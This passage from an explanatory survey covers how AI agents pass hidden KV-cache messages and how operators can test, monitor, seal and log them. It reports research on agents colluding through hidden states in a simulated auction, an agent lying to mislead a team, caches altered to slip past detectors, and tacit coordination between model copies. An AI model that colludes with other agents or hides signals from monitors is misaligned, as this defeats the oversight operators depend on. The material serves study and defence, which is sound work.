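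influence of *k* on *j* = D_KL[ p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

Here mₖ is agent *k*'s message, sⱼ is what agent *j* can see, and aⱼ is *j*'s next action. D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are the same.

Replacing a message with a normal one that has the wrong content is a more reliable test than deleting it. Lowe and colleagues warn that deleting a message may make a network fail because the input is unlike anything in its training, even if the message contained nothing useful.

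### One receiver, four messages

Zhang and Emu intervene just before the cache enters the final agent. They keep that agent's model, prompt and settings fixed, and give it one of four things:

- the real message, which the earlier agents made for this problem
- a message of similar length that the same agents made for another problem in the same benchmark
- a message that the final agent made for itself about this problem, with the same amount of computation
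- no message.

They then calculate five measures. In this table, *U* is the final agent's average accuracy and *D* is the average distance between its predictions in two settings:

| Measure | Formula | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | I(M; X) | The real message *M* contains information about *X*, such as whether the sender's own answer was right | Whether the final agent uses it |
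| Positive listening | D(real, none) | Having a message changes the final agent's predictions | Whether the content matters |
| Causal influence of communication | D(real, other) | It matters which problem the message is about | Whether the change is an improvement |
| Content-attributable gain | U(real) − U(other) | Content about this problem changes accuracy | Whether the final agent could have produced that content itself |
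| Self-substitution gap | U(real) − U(self) | The other agents' message is better or worse than the final agent's own | Which part of the message makes the difference |

*I* is mutual information, or how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about *X*.

A change in predictions doesn't necessarily change accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, messages improved accuracy even in runs where they barely affected the prediction of the first token. In other tests, messages changed that prediction substantially without improving accuracy.

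The effects on accuracy add up exactly:

U(real) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(real) − U(other)]

The left side is the overall effect of the real message. The first bracket is the effect of a message about another problem, and the second is the gain or loss from having the right content.

### Splitting the effect in two

Zhang and Emu found these effects, in percentage points:

| Benchmark and model | Problems | Overall effect | Message about another problem | Right content |
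|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths), Qwen3-4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science), Qwen3-4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

With Qwen3-4B on school maths, a message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and a message with the right content recovered 5.17 of them. Because these effects nearly cancel, the real message seems to do almost nothing.

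On MATH-500, the same model solved nine more of the 60 problems with the real message than with no message. With messages about other problems, it solved five more than with no message, so the content of the real message accounted for only four of the nine.

The larger model behaved differently. On school maths, messages about other problems raised its score, and the right content lowered it slightly. On MATH-500, messages about other problems produced all but 1.88 points of its ten-point gain, and 1.88 points is less than one problem out of 40.

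The final agent's own messages gave mixed results. With Qwen3-4B on school maths, they scored two points higher than the other agents' messages, though this could be chance. The right content was useful there, but it didn't have to come from another agent. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, they scored ten points lower than the real messages, no better than no message at all. It is hard to see why a cache about the wrong problem would help more than the agent's own work on the right one. The ten-point gap comes from a single run of 40 problems, and its 95 percent interval is 2.5 to 20 points.

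The other intervals are wide too. The estimated gain from the right content on MATH-500 is 6.67 points, with an interval from 0.42 to 12.50. Zhang and Emu set a margin of one point either way for calling an effect negligible, and none of the intervals they plot for content or for the value of another agent fits inside it. So the results don't show that content is worthless in the tests where its estimated effect is small.

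### A larger test found smaller effects

The following month, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, reported a similar test with 500 problems and five runs for each setting. They discuss Zhang and Emu's study as concurrent work. They also ran the receiver without a message, so their results split in the same way:

| Benchmark and model | Overall effect | Message about another problem | Right content | Right content in Zhang and Emu's test |
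|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.60 | −3.12 | +1.52 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +0.64 | +0.64 | 0.00 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | −7.36 | −7.56 | +0.20 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | −0.04 | +0.32 | −0.36 | +1.56 |
| MedQA (medical exams), Qwen3-8B | +11.00 | +10.60 | +0.40 | – |

The pattern for Qwen3-4B on school maths appears again, with smaller effects. The harm from the right content with Qwen3-8B does not reappear, so it was probably chance. In all seven of their tests with Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues ruled out that the right content changed accuracy by more than 2.8 points in either direction. They chose that margin because Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8 percent over text teams.

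Cheng and colleagues did not use MATH-500, where Zhang and Emu found the largest effect of content, or the programming benchmarks, which have too few problems for their design. Content may well matter more on hard problems, where the final agent is less likely to succeed alone.

On the medical questions, nearly all of the 11-point gain came from having any message at all. Answer format seems to be part of the reason. Without a message, the scoring software could not recognise a choice in 554 of 2,500 answers, compared with 34 with the real message. Zhang and Emu scored such answers as zero and cut every answer off at 2,048 tokens, so something similar may explain part of the gain on MATH-500.

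Other studies found similar results. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reported that LatentMAS scored 4.86 points higher on ARC-Challenge than the receiver alone, but only 0.60 points of that gain depended on the message being about the right question. For Cache-to-Cache, which converts one model's cache for another, the gain was 15.44 points, of which only 0.42 depended on the message being about the right question. Using much stronger senders with Cache-to-Cache also made little difference. Across the range of senders, their own accuracy rose by 29.85 points, but the receiver's rose by only 3.54.

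### When only the sender knows the facts

In these benchmarks, the final agent has the whole question and can often answer it without help. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a test that it couldn't answer alone. The sender saw four invented facts, such as that "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel". The receiver saw only a signal word and had to choose which of four names it belonged to.

With the real cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from facts that couldn't answer the question, it got 23 to 25 percent right, about the same as guessing. With the cache from another question, it got about 11 percent right, because in about 64 percent of cases it gave the answer that would have been correct for that other question.

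So LatentMAS can deliver content that the receiver uses, at least when the receiver needs it. Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect in a similar relay, where changing one of the sender's private facts shifted the probability of the receiver's answer by 13.8 points. If A and B both have the supplier's sheet, the cable job is like the school maths problems, and A's cache may add little. But if only A has the sheet, B is unlikely to get the unit right without information from A.

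It is less clear that the facts travel in the latent steps. The cache also covers the sender's prompt, which contained the facts. When Cheng and colleagues passed on only the newest latent steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5 percent. Most of the answers also became unreadable, so the result doesn't settle the question, but it suggests the receiver was mainly using the cached prompt. If so, an inspector would benefit, because the sender's prompt is ordinary text that a firm can keep.

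Other hidden channels did worse on the same test. With Cache-to-Cache, the real cache did no better than one from another question. KVComm, which passed the caches of 11 selected layers out of 36, gave the receiver an advantage of about nine points. KITE succeeded with a single layer, but its benchmarks gave the solver the question, so its success doesn't show that it could deliver facts only the sender has.

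Training can make the content of the hidden message matter much more. Wu and colleagues trained an interface that passes a small model the cache a large model forms while drafting an answer. The small model then scored 78.0 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 37.5 percent alone and 36.4 percent with messages about other questions. The large model writes its draft as text, so a firm could also log the draft.

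### What this means for efficiency claims

LatentMAS is still faster than a team exchanging text, but usually slower than a single model. On school maths with Qwen3-4B, the final agent was slightly more accurate in both audits when it received no message, so an operator would do better to leave out the other agents.

Where any message helps, a firm might save more by storing one cache and reusing it for every question. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B, this might keep more than half of the 15-point gain without running the planner, critic and refiner each time. But the audits used many different replacement messages, and a single stored one might do worse.

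Yang and colleagues tested a related shortcut. They kept the earlier agents' prompts in the cache but left out the latent steps. Averaged over seven benchmarks, accuracy was:

| | Single model | Cached prompts only | Full LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1% | 79.2% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1% | 81.6% | 64.2% |

Here the extra instructions helped and the latent steps hurt performance, particularly in programming. Before crediting a gain to agents sharing their thoughts, a developer should check whether sharing only their prompts would work as well.

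### Measuring influence without reading the message

An engineer can use the same replacements to test for influence in the cable job. Suppose that A and B both have the supplier's sheet, A passes B a cache, and B writes 91 metres. The engineer can run B many times with A's cache, with a cache from an unrelated job, and with none, and see which answer is most common:

| No cache | Unrelated cache | A's cache | Likely explanation |
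|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 91 | 91 | B would have found the error without A |
| 300 | 91 | 91 | Receiving any cache made B more careful or changed how it worked |
| 300 | 300 | 91 | Something specific in A's cache corrected the figure |

The engineer has to choose the unrelated cache carefully. If it comes from a job that needed 40 metres, B might write 40, which would show that B uses such messages but not what B would have done without A. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* that a wrong message can be much worse than none. They trained a hidden channel between models that write by repeatedly revising a whole passage, and divided the facts for each science question between two agents. The receiving agent got 80.8 percent right with the real message, 72.6 percent with no message and 46.8 percent with a message from another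 question.

Random numbers are an even worse replacement. When Cheng and colleagues filled the cache with noise that had the same average and spread as the original, Qwen3-8B got none of 2,500 medical answers right. This failure shows that the cache affects the receiver, but not whether the original message was useful.

Even the last row of the table doesn't identify what in A's cache mattered. The engineer could change the heading on A's copy of the sheet to "metres", let A make a new cache, and see whether B goes back to 300. Zhang and Emu also describe a way to narrow down the location. The engineer starts with the unrelated cache, restores one part of the real one, and calculates how much of the effect returns:

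share restored = (L_part − L_other) / (L_real − L_other)

*L* uses log-probabilities to measure how strongly B favours the answer. The share is near 1 when the restored part accounts for nearly all of the effect, and near 0 when it accounts for very little.

The published averages can't show whether A's cache caused a particular order for 91 metres, so the engineer has to rerun that order to find out. A gain of five points could mean that the right content corrected five answers in every hundred and made none wrong, or that it corrected 25 and made 20 wrong. Influence can also be rare. In the games that Jaques and colleagues studied, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10 percent of time steps.

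## Watching and authenticating a channel the transcript does not show

After something goes wrong, an engineer can rerun one cable order with a different cache. A platform that hosts many agents also has to decide which of their hidden messages to investigate, and to check that nobody altered a message in transit. In 2026, researchers tested a monitor that picks out suspicious messages and two kinds of seal meant to show tampering.

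### A cartel in a simulated auction

*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tests its monitor on a simulated auction. An auctioneer announces an item and a base price, each agent chooses from a list of possible bids, and the highest bid wins. Some agents belong to a cartel that tries to keep bids low. Software pairs up the cartel's members, takes a hidden state from one and inserts it into the other's input. The public record shows only the bid that follows.

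For every handoff it monitors, the platform keeps a private record of both agents' internal states and the score the receiver gave each possible bid. This record has the same identifier as the public bid, so an inspector can tell exactly which state an agent had received when it made the bid. Matching them by time instead could easily lead to mix-ups when many agents bid at once. The shared identifier shows only that the agent received the state, not that the state influenced the bid. Kaur and colleagues use three checks to look for harmful influence.

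The monitor first measures how unusual the state is by comparing each number in it with that number's average and spread in ordinary messages about the same task. It learns only from ordinary messages, so it doesn't need examples of every code a cartel might invent.

Next, the monitor compares the receiver's choice with a matched control, preferably the same decision with the hidden message blocked. If *p* gives the probability of each bid with the suspicious state and *q* gives it in the control, the score is

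S₂ = max(0, E_q[bid] − E_p[bid]) + 5 · D_KL(p ‖ q)

E is the average bid, and D_KL again measures how far apart the two distributions are. Suppose an agent can bid 100 or 110 credits. With the message blocked, it is equally likely to choose either, so its average bid is 105. With the message, it chooses 100 with a probability of 80 percent, and the average falls to 102:

S₂ = (105 − 102) + 5 × [0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5)] ≈ 3 + 0.96 = 3.96

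If the message had pushed the agent toward 110 by the same amount, the score would be only 0.96, because the first part of the formula counts only lower bids. The relative weight of the two parts depends on the unit of money. If bids were measured in hundredths of a credit, the first part would be 300 and the second would still be 0.96.

For the last check, Kaur and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a state from a few active features (here, at most 16). The score rises if the network rebuilds the state badly, or if the active features are rare or absent in ordinary messages. An inspector can start with these features, but someone still has to work out what each one responds to.

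The monitor applies the checks in order. It counts a state's effect on the bid only if the state is more unusual than 95 percent of ordinary messages, and it counts the features only if that effect passes a similar limit.

### How well the monitor ranked the handoffs

Kaur and colleagues used four small open-weight models, from the Qwen, Mistral, Vicuna and Phi families. The figures below are AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of collusive above innocent handoffs scores 1:

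| Check | Both agents from one family | Agents from different families |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual state | 0.758 | 0.628 |
| Effect on the bid | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Unusual features | 0.781 | 0.629 |
| All three in order | 0.993 | 0.854 |

The combination probably does better because each check has a blind spot. The private record includes the sender's state even when the software blocks delivery, so a test for unusual states can't easily tell a delivered signal from a withheld one. A change in the bid isn't suspicious by itself, since ordinary messages also affect bids.

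With three of the model families in this simulation, the hidden signal cut the auctioneer's revenue by 11 to 12 credits and raised the share of very low bids by 56 to 63 percentage points, but with Vicuna, revenue hardly changed.

In markets of 25 to 100 bidders, all running on one very small Qwen model, the full monitor scored between 0.917 and 1.000. The test for an effect on the bid scored 1.000 by itself in every market, while the test for unusual states scored 0.500 to 0.667. Requiring an unusual state first therefore never improved the score here, and slightly lowered it in the smaller markets. The tests were also tiny, with eight records in the smallest and 48 in the largest.

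Kaur and colleagues point out that with 100 bidders the monitor had to inspect at most 20 handoffs, or 0.2 percent of the number of possible sender-receiver pairs. But those 20 were the cartel's own handoffs, which the software had scheduled. A platform that doesn't know who belongs to a cartel would have to inspect handoffs between honest agents too.

### What the auction leaves open

Kaur and colleagues gave the cartel a fixed signal, prepared in advance to make low bids more likely. They told the receivers to expect a private state and work out its strategic intent. The results show that the monitor can detect a strong, planted signal, but they provide little evidence about whether it could detect a weaker one that agents might develop themselves.

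The collusive examples in the tests that produced the 0.993 and 0.854 included cases where the agents colluded in public text and the hidden state was ordinary, so those figures don't measure how well the monitor finds hidden signals either. Only the large-market tests counted hidden signals alone.

The second check needs a matched control for every decision it examines. A platform that runs the receiver's model could get one by scoring each bid twice, once with the hidden message and once without. This takes more computation but is feasible. The platform can't do this if the receiver runs on another company's computers.

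A much simpler rule might also do well. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) studied committees in which some agents secretly pushed for one option. A rule that flagged any vote for that option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without using internal states. Kaur and colleagues don't report how well flagging low bids would work, so it is hard to tell how much the hidden records add.

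Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether probes detect collusion or only the instruction to collude. They gave some agents the instruction along with a note that they had declined it. A probe of the kind Rose and colleagues used for collusion hidden in ordinary text could not tell these agents from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). The best new probe could, but its score fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

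The auction partly guards against this problem. In the large markets, the innocent examples include cartel members whose hidden message the software blocked, so a monitor that detected only cartel membership would have raised false alarms. But no agent received the signal and declined to follow it.

Some honest messages would also look suspicious. If an agent passed on news that an item was damaged, the state might well be unusual and the receiver would bid less. Kaur and colleagues don't report how many honest handoffs would set off an alarm.

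Mohsin and Rahman's results still give a good reason to monitor internal states. In 57 percent of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the secret option in public before the vote. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, their best reader of the agents' public positions caught 5 percent of attempts and their best probe caught 86 percent. Even if the probe mostly detects a secret instruction, it would be useful to an inspector who can't see the instructions.

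### False evidence as text and as internal state

A single agent can mislead a team without colluding with another. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) compared the harm a dishonest agent does through text and through a KV cache. It used 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark in which each agent has evidence that the others lack. Several specialists each read their own evidence and write a short public statement. A coordinator then answers from the specialists' full KV caches in the latent version, and from only their statements in the text version.

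When all the specialists were honest, Qwen3-4B answered 22 questions correctly from caches and 15 from statements, a gap that could be due to chance. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, another benchmark that requires several pieces of evidence, the scores were 45.0 percent with caches and 24.4 percent with statements. The comparison favours caches because a cache covers everything the specialist read, which a short statement can't do.

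Brito and Baquero then told one specialist in each team to support a particular wrong answer. They ran the honest latent team again for this comparison, and it got 21 right this time:

| Correct answers out of 65 | All specialists honest | One specialist lying |
|---|---|---|
| Caches | 21 | 15 |
| Written statements | 15 | 21 |

At face value, the results show that a liar harms a team that shares caches and helps a team that writes, which is hard to believe. The text team got 18 to 21 answers right in each of the four attack experiments, so the 15 it got with honest specialists is probably a poor baseline. For the team that shares caches, the 95 percent interval for the liar's effect runs from a loss of 20 percentage points to a gain of 1.5, which includes no effect. The study therefore doesn't establish that a lie does more harm as an internal state than as text.

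The coordinator in the latent team gave the liar's preferred answer to 27 questions. It would have answered some of these wrong even without the liar, since the honest team missed 44 questions.

The lies were hard to catch from the written statements alone. A verifier given the statements but not the evidence behind them rejected 33 of the 65 liars and 89 of the 188 honest specialists, barely better than chance. An inspector who can check "300 metres" against the supplier's sheet is in a much better position than one who can only judge whether it sounds plausible.

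The caches were clearly more fragile when Brito and Baquero corrupted them directly instead of having a specialist lie. Two crude kinds of damage reduced the team's correct answers from 21 to none, while the public statements still looked normal. A filter for abnormally large numbers caught both kinds every time and never rejected an honest cache. But it missed all 65 caches that an attacker with full access to the coordinator's model made to look normal, and these left the team with five correct answers. A trained detector did no better than dropping specialists at random when the attacker knew how it worked.

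The auction monitor could have the same weakness, because it gives a low rank to any state that looks ordinary, even one that changes the bid a lot.

### Sealing the cache

Tampering in transit between agents is easier to deal with. Brito and Baquero attach an HMAC to each cache, a short code computed from the data and a secret key. The receiving software computes the code again and rejects the cache if the two differ, which they will if even one number in the cache has changed. The code also covers the specialist's identity, the session, the model and the public statement, so nobody can pass off a cache from another job as the right one.

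The software accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The cryptography should guarantee this, so the result mainly shows that the software works. When the team dropped one specialist's rejected cache and answered from the rest, it got 22 questions right, as many as the honest team in the first run. This suggests that the coordinator wasn't making much use of that specialist's evidence.

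Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the seal inside the cache. A secret key selects 16 of every 128 numbers and a plus or minus sign σ for each. The software shifts each selected number slightly:

marked value = original value + ασ, where σ is +1 or −1

Software with the key checks the mark by multiplying each selected number by its sign, σ. This gives the original value times σ, plus α, because σ² is always 1. The signs are random, so the original values times σ tend to average out to zero over thousands of numbers, leaving α. The mark barely affects the agents' work. On 500 school maths problems, a team of four agents was right 92.4 percent of the time with marks and 92.0 percent without.

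In 1,500 handoffs, the right key always gave a score of at least 0.291 and a wrong key never gave more than 0.007. Beheshti and Xu count a cache as verified if it scores above 0.01. This works well against a forged cache made without the key, but much less well against changes to a genuine one:

| Cache | Average score | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Compressed to 8 bits per number | 0.296 | 93.0% |
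| Random changes to the values | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Attack prepared from earlier runs | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Much larger random changes | 0.036 | 1.0% |

All of these scores are above 0.01, so the software would verify every cache, including those that ruined the team's answers. By 100 percent detection under attack, Beheshti and Xu mean that the mark was still detectable. A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because harmless compression lowered the score more than the prepared attack did.

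Comparing a cache with a clean copy does reveal tampering. In one test, Beheshti and Xu altered 17 of the 36 layers and identified every one by comparing scores before and after. But an engineer who has the clean copy could compare the cached numbers directly, without the scores. An HMAC detects even the smallest change without a copy, although it would also reject a cache that someone had legitimately compressed in transit.

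An inspector can also use the mark to check whether one agent's work reached another, and this use may matter more. In LatentMAS, each agent adds to the cache it inherits, so earlier marks stay in place. The planner's mark was present in the last agent's cache in all 500 normal runs, but in only 3 of 500 when the critic discarded the planner's work and substituted its own. If the planner's mark is missing, the inspector has good evidence that the planner's work never reached the last agent through the cache.

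### Genuine and still wrong

Suppose A in the cable job misreads the supplier's sheet and passes B a cache that leads B to order 300 metres. A's software seals the cache correctly and B's software verifies it. The inspector can then prove that the cache came from A and that nobody altered it on the way, so A's owner can't blame the network. The seal doesn't show whether A read the sheet correctly or was honest.

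Brito and Baquero state that an HMAC also offers no protection against a specialist that deliberately makes a misleading cache and seals it itself. Beheshti and Xu say much the same about an agent that reads its input, marks its cache properly and still produces biased content.

A signature on a written message has the same limit, but anyone can compare the signed sentence with the sheet. To check a sealed cache, the inspector has to use a trained reader or replacement tests.

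### What an operator has to store

All these checks need material that an ordinary transcript leaves out, and caches are very large. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, with eight sets of keys and values in each layer and 128 numbers in each key or value. At two bytes per number, one position in the cache takes

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

where the first 2 is for keys and values. Suppose A's instructions and the supplier's sheet come to 1,200 tokens and A takes 40 latent steps, making 1,240 positions:

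| What the firm stores | Size |
|---|---|
| A's cache | 183 megabytes |
| The text A read, at four bytes per token | 4.8 kilobytes |
| A message saying "the lengths are in feet, so use 91 metres" | About 40 bytes |

A firm with 10,000 such handoffs a day would produce about 1.8 terabytes of caches each day. Keeping them for six months, the minimum the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems' logs, would take around 330 terabytes. The text that the senders read over the same period would take less than 9 gigabytes.

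Even researchers who study these caches don't always keep or publish them. Brito and Baquero had saved only descriptions of the caches from their earlier attacks, so they had to test separately whether the HMAC would detect a change to the cached numbers. Mohsin and Rahman published their transcripts and scores but left out about 120 gigabytes of internal states, supplying a program to recompute them instead.

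Commercial services delete their caches soon after use. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* gives a limit of one hour after a cache's last use, or up to 24 hours with extended retention. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a lifetime of five minutes or one hour. An investigation that began the next day would usually be too late to examine the cache.

A firm that keeps only the inputs and recomputes the states has to prove that the recomputed states match the originals. An HMAC cannot prove this, because different graphics cards round numbers slightly differently and a single changed bit gives a different code.

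*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) solves a similar problem for companies that rent out models. The software stores a fingerprint of the largest numbers in the model's last hidden states, because rounding affects those least. Someone else can then rerun the model and check whether the new states match the fingerprint within a set tolerance. In the paper's tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

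The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the hidden states. At that rate, A's 1,240 positions would need about 10 kilobytes. Ong and colleagues designed the method for models that write text, so someone would have to adapt it to latent steps and test it again. The fingerprint also can't replace the inputs, so the firm can't rerun A if it has lost A's prompt.

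### What an operator has to control

Storage is only part of the cost, since most of the checks also require the operator to run the models itself:

| What the inspector wants to know | What the operator must keep | What the operator must control |
|---|---|---|
| Did this cache come from A unaltered? | The seal and a record of the handoff | The secret keys |
| Was it unusual? | Statistics on ordinary handoffs, and this cache | Access to internal states |
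| Did it change B's answer? | The cache, or the means to recompute it, and B's other inputs | The exact version of B's model, and the ability to rerun it |
| What did it contain? | Labelled examples for training a reader, and this cache | Access to internal states |
| Was it true? | The supplier's sheet | Nothing beyond access to the sheet |

An HMAC or KVMARK seal can protect an operator against an intruder, but neither proves to an outside auditor that the operator didn't replace the cache. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also create a valid one, because both tasks use the same key. KVMARK has a similar weakness, since the operator can derive every agent's key from a master key it holds. Proof would require each agent's owner to sign digitally with a private key that the operator never holds, and someone else to store a copy of the record.

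An operator that owns only some of the agents is also limited in what it can do once it finds a problem. Kaur and colleagues tried replacing the cartel's hidden messages with ordinary ones. Written instructions alone moved bidding 12 percent of the way back to normal. With full access to a quarter of the cartel's agents and written instructions for the rest, bidding moved 35 percent of the way back, and with full access to three quarters, it moved 93 percent.

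In the cable job, if A belongs to the supplier and B to the firm, the firm can measure A's influence on the order by keeping the cache it received and rerunning B without it. To find out why A's cache pointed to 300 metres, the firm would need A's prompt and model, which only the supplier has.

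## Coordination with no channel: copies of one model making matching choices

Two agents with no channel can still make matching choices, but they leave nothing like a cache for a firm to seal, store or replace. In the cable job, A and B separately answered 91 metres because they were copies of one model reading the same sheet. Copies can also match when there is no right answer, either because they share habits or because each works out what the other will probably do.

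### Focal points

Suppose two people each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they name the same one. If they chose at random, they would match once in a hundred tries. But *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often name 1, 50 or 100. Each of these numbers is a focal point, a choice that stands out for reasons unrelated to the prize, so each person expects the other to pick it too.

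Copies of one model have a further advantage, since each can predict the other by asking what it would do itself. They may not even need to think about each other. If a model gives answer *r* with probability *p*ᵣ, two copies that choose independently match with probability

Σ pᵣ²

If a model outputs 50 in 80 percent of runs and 1 in the rest, two copies would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time without trying to coordinate.

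Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, separated habit from deliberate matching. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and some earned one for differing. These are the shares of pairs that gave the same answer:

| | No reason to match | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
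|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Random choices would match about 8 percent of the time for months and 4 percent for letters of the alphabet. Most of the copies' agreement was present even when they had no reason to match, but rewarding matches did change their choices. The models answered "1" 5.8 percent of the time when asked for any positive number and 78.8 percent of the time when they had to match a partner.

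The reward may matter more than the gap between 58 and 72 percent suggests, because only the rewarded models were told to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues gave 14 of the models that instruction without a reward, copies matched 45 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent when they had neither.

Different models coordinate less than copies of one model, though still more than people. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found a larger gap in a stag hunt, a game in which players gain most if they all take a risk. Without messages, agents from four model families never cooperated, while agents in a version with same-family coalitions cooperated 52.2 percent of the time.

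A model's focal points can also differ from people's. People asked to coordinate on one of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario mostly chose Florida, but Aharon and colleagues found that models tended to choose whichever came first in the list. More reasoning didn't help; GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and still picked the first option.

### When copies need to differ

Thinking alike is a handicap when agents should make different choices, such as searching different rooms. Two copies of a model with no randomness will always make the same choice if they get identical prompts. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies could avoid matching more often than they otherwise did. When told to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, they matched only 12 percent of the time.

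In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other players were copies of it. They rotated the option labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like coordination. They scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard benchmark of players who choose independently. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five of seven types of two-player game. Several smaller models scored above 0 when they had to match but below −0.5 when they had to differ. The researchers tested only the open-weight models in teams, and most of those scored below 0 once each agent had three options.

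Agents can avoid this problem if names or positions tell them apart. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), robots on a grid sometimes competed for the same goal. Each robot's copy of the model separately named the robot that should get it, so the copies only had to give the same name instead of making different choices. Over 8,511 conflicts, the share settled at the first attempt ranged from 60.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 99.0 percent for Gemma 4 12B. Most conflicts involved two robots, for which random naming would succeed half the time.

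The robots had exchanged their rankings of the goals once beforehand, and every copy saw the same distances. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero, and the copies' prompts differed only in which robot was answering. Much of the 99 percent may therefore come from one model giving the same answer twice. That answer was usually good, and groups running on Gemma 4 12B finished on average within about 0.6 steps of the best possible plan.

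### Ten agents and a hidden number

In those games, agents mostly chose once. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) studied whether agents can develop different roles over many rounds. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents don't know how many others there are or what the others guessed.

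In Riedl's example, ten agents must guess numbers that add up to 55. If every agent guesses 5, the total is 50, and if every agent guesses 6, it is 60. Agents that all react the same way will alternate between these totals forever. To reach 55, they must guess different numbers, for instance with five agents guessing 5 and five guessing 6.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

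- The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to guess the midpoint of the range that was still possible.
- The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who loves classical music.
- The "theory of mind" prompt added a character and an instruction to consider what others might guess and to complement them.

The agents could not send messages, but they could still affect each other through the feedback they all saw. One agent's guess could tip the total from too low to too high. An inspector can log the feedback completely, since it is one bit per round until the group succeeds.

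### Information that only a pair contains

To look for coordination, Riedl measured how well agents' current guesses predict what happens next. Suppose agents A and B each guess high or low, all four combinations are equally common, and the next total is too high exactly when one of them guessed high and the other low. Knowing A's guess alone leaves the odds at 50–50, and so does knowing B's. Knowing both makes the result certain. The pair provides one bit of information that neither agent provides alone, which Riedl calls synergy. If A and B always guessed alike, anything one guess revealed would be redundant with the other. In general,

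information from the pair = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergy

and in the example this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1.

Riedl applied this to each pair's next guesses. Another measure tested whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' guesses do, adding up each guess's separate predictive power. A third tested how well any three agents jointly predict the group's next error, as a sign that they are working towards the same goal.

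Short games can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the real data with shuffled versions. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round. If A always guesses 5 and B always guesses 6, their total is still 11 after the swaps, but neither keeps a steady role. Another rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which breaks the connection between what agents do now and what the group does later. Riedl also used simulated agents that narrow down the range mechanically, without coordinating.

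### Different teamwork, similar success

The prompts did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups found the number, but they did change how the agents behaved. With the theory-of-mind prompt, but not the other two, three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error better than shuffled data did (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). More groups also developed lasting differences between agents. In Riedl's repeat with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of groups with such differences rose from 64 percent with the plain prompt to 77 percent with personas and 86 percent with the theory-of-mind prompt.

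Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both (p = 0.014). This fits the game, where agents have to aim for the same total with different guesses. Weaker models may not benefit from thinking about other agents. Llama 3.1 8B groups succeeded 11 percent of the time with the plain prompt and 5.5 percent with the theory-of-mind prompt.

The evidence for synergy is less solid. On the measure based on the group's error, about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed a test that 5 percent should pass by chance. Only the pooled results were highly significant. On the measure for pairs, 32 percent of groups passed, but the theory-of-mind groups passed least often, at 18 percent.

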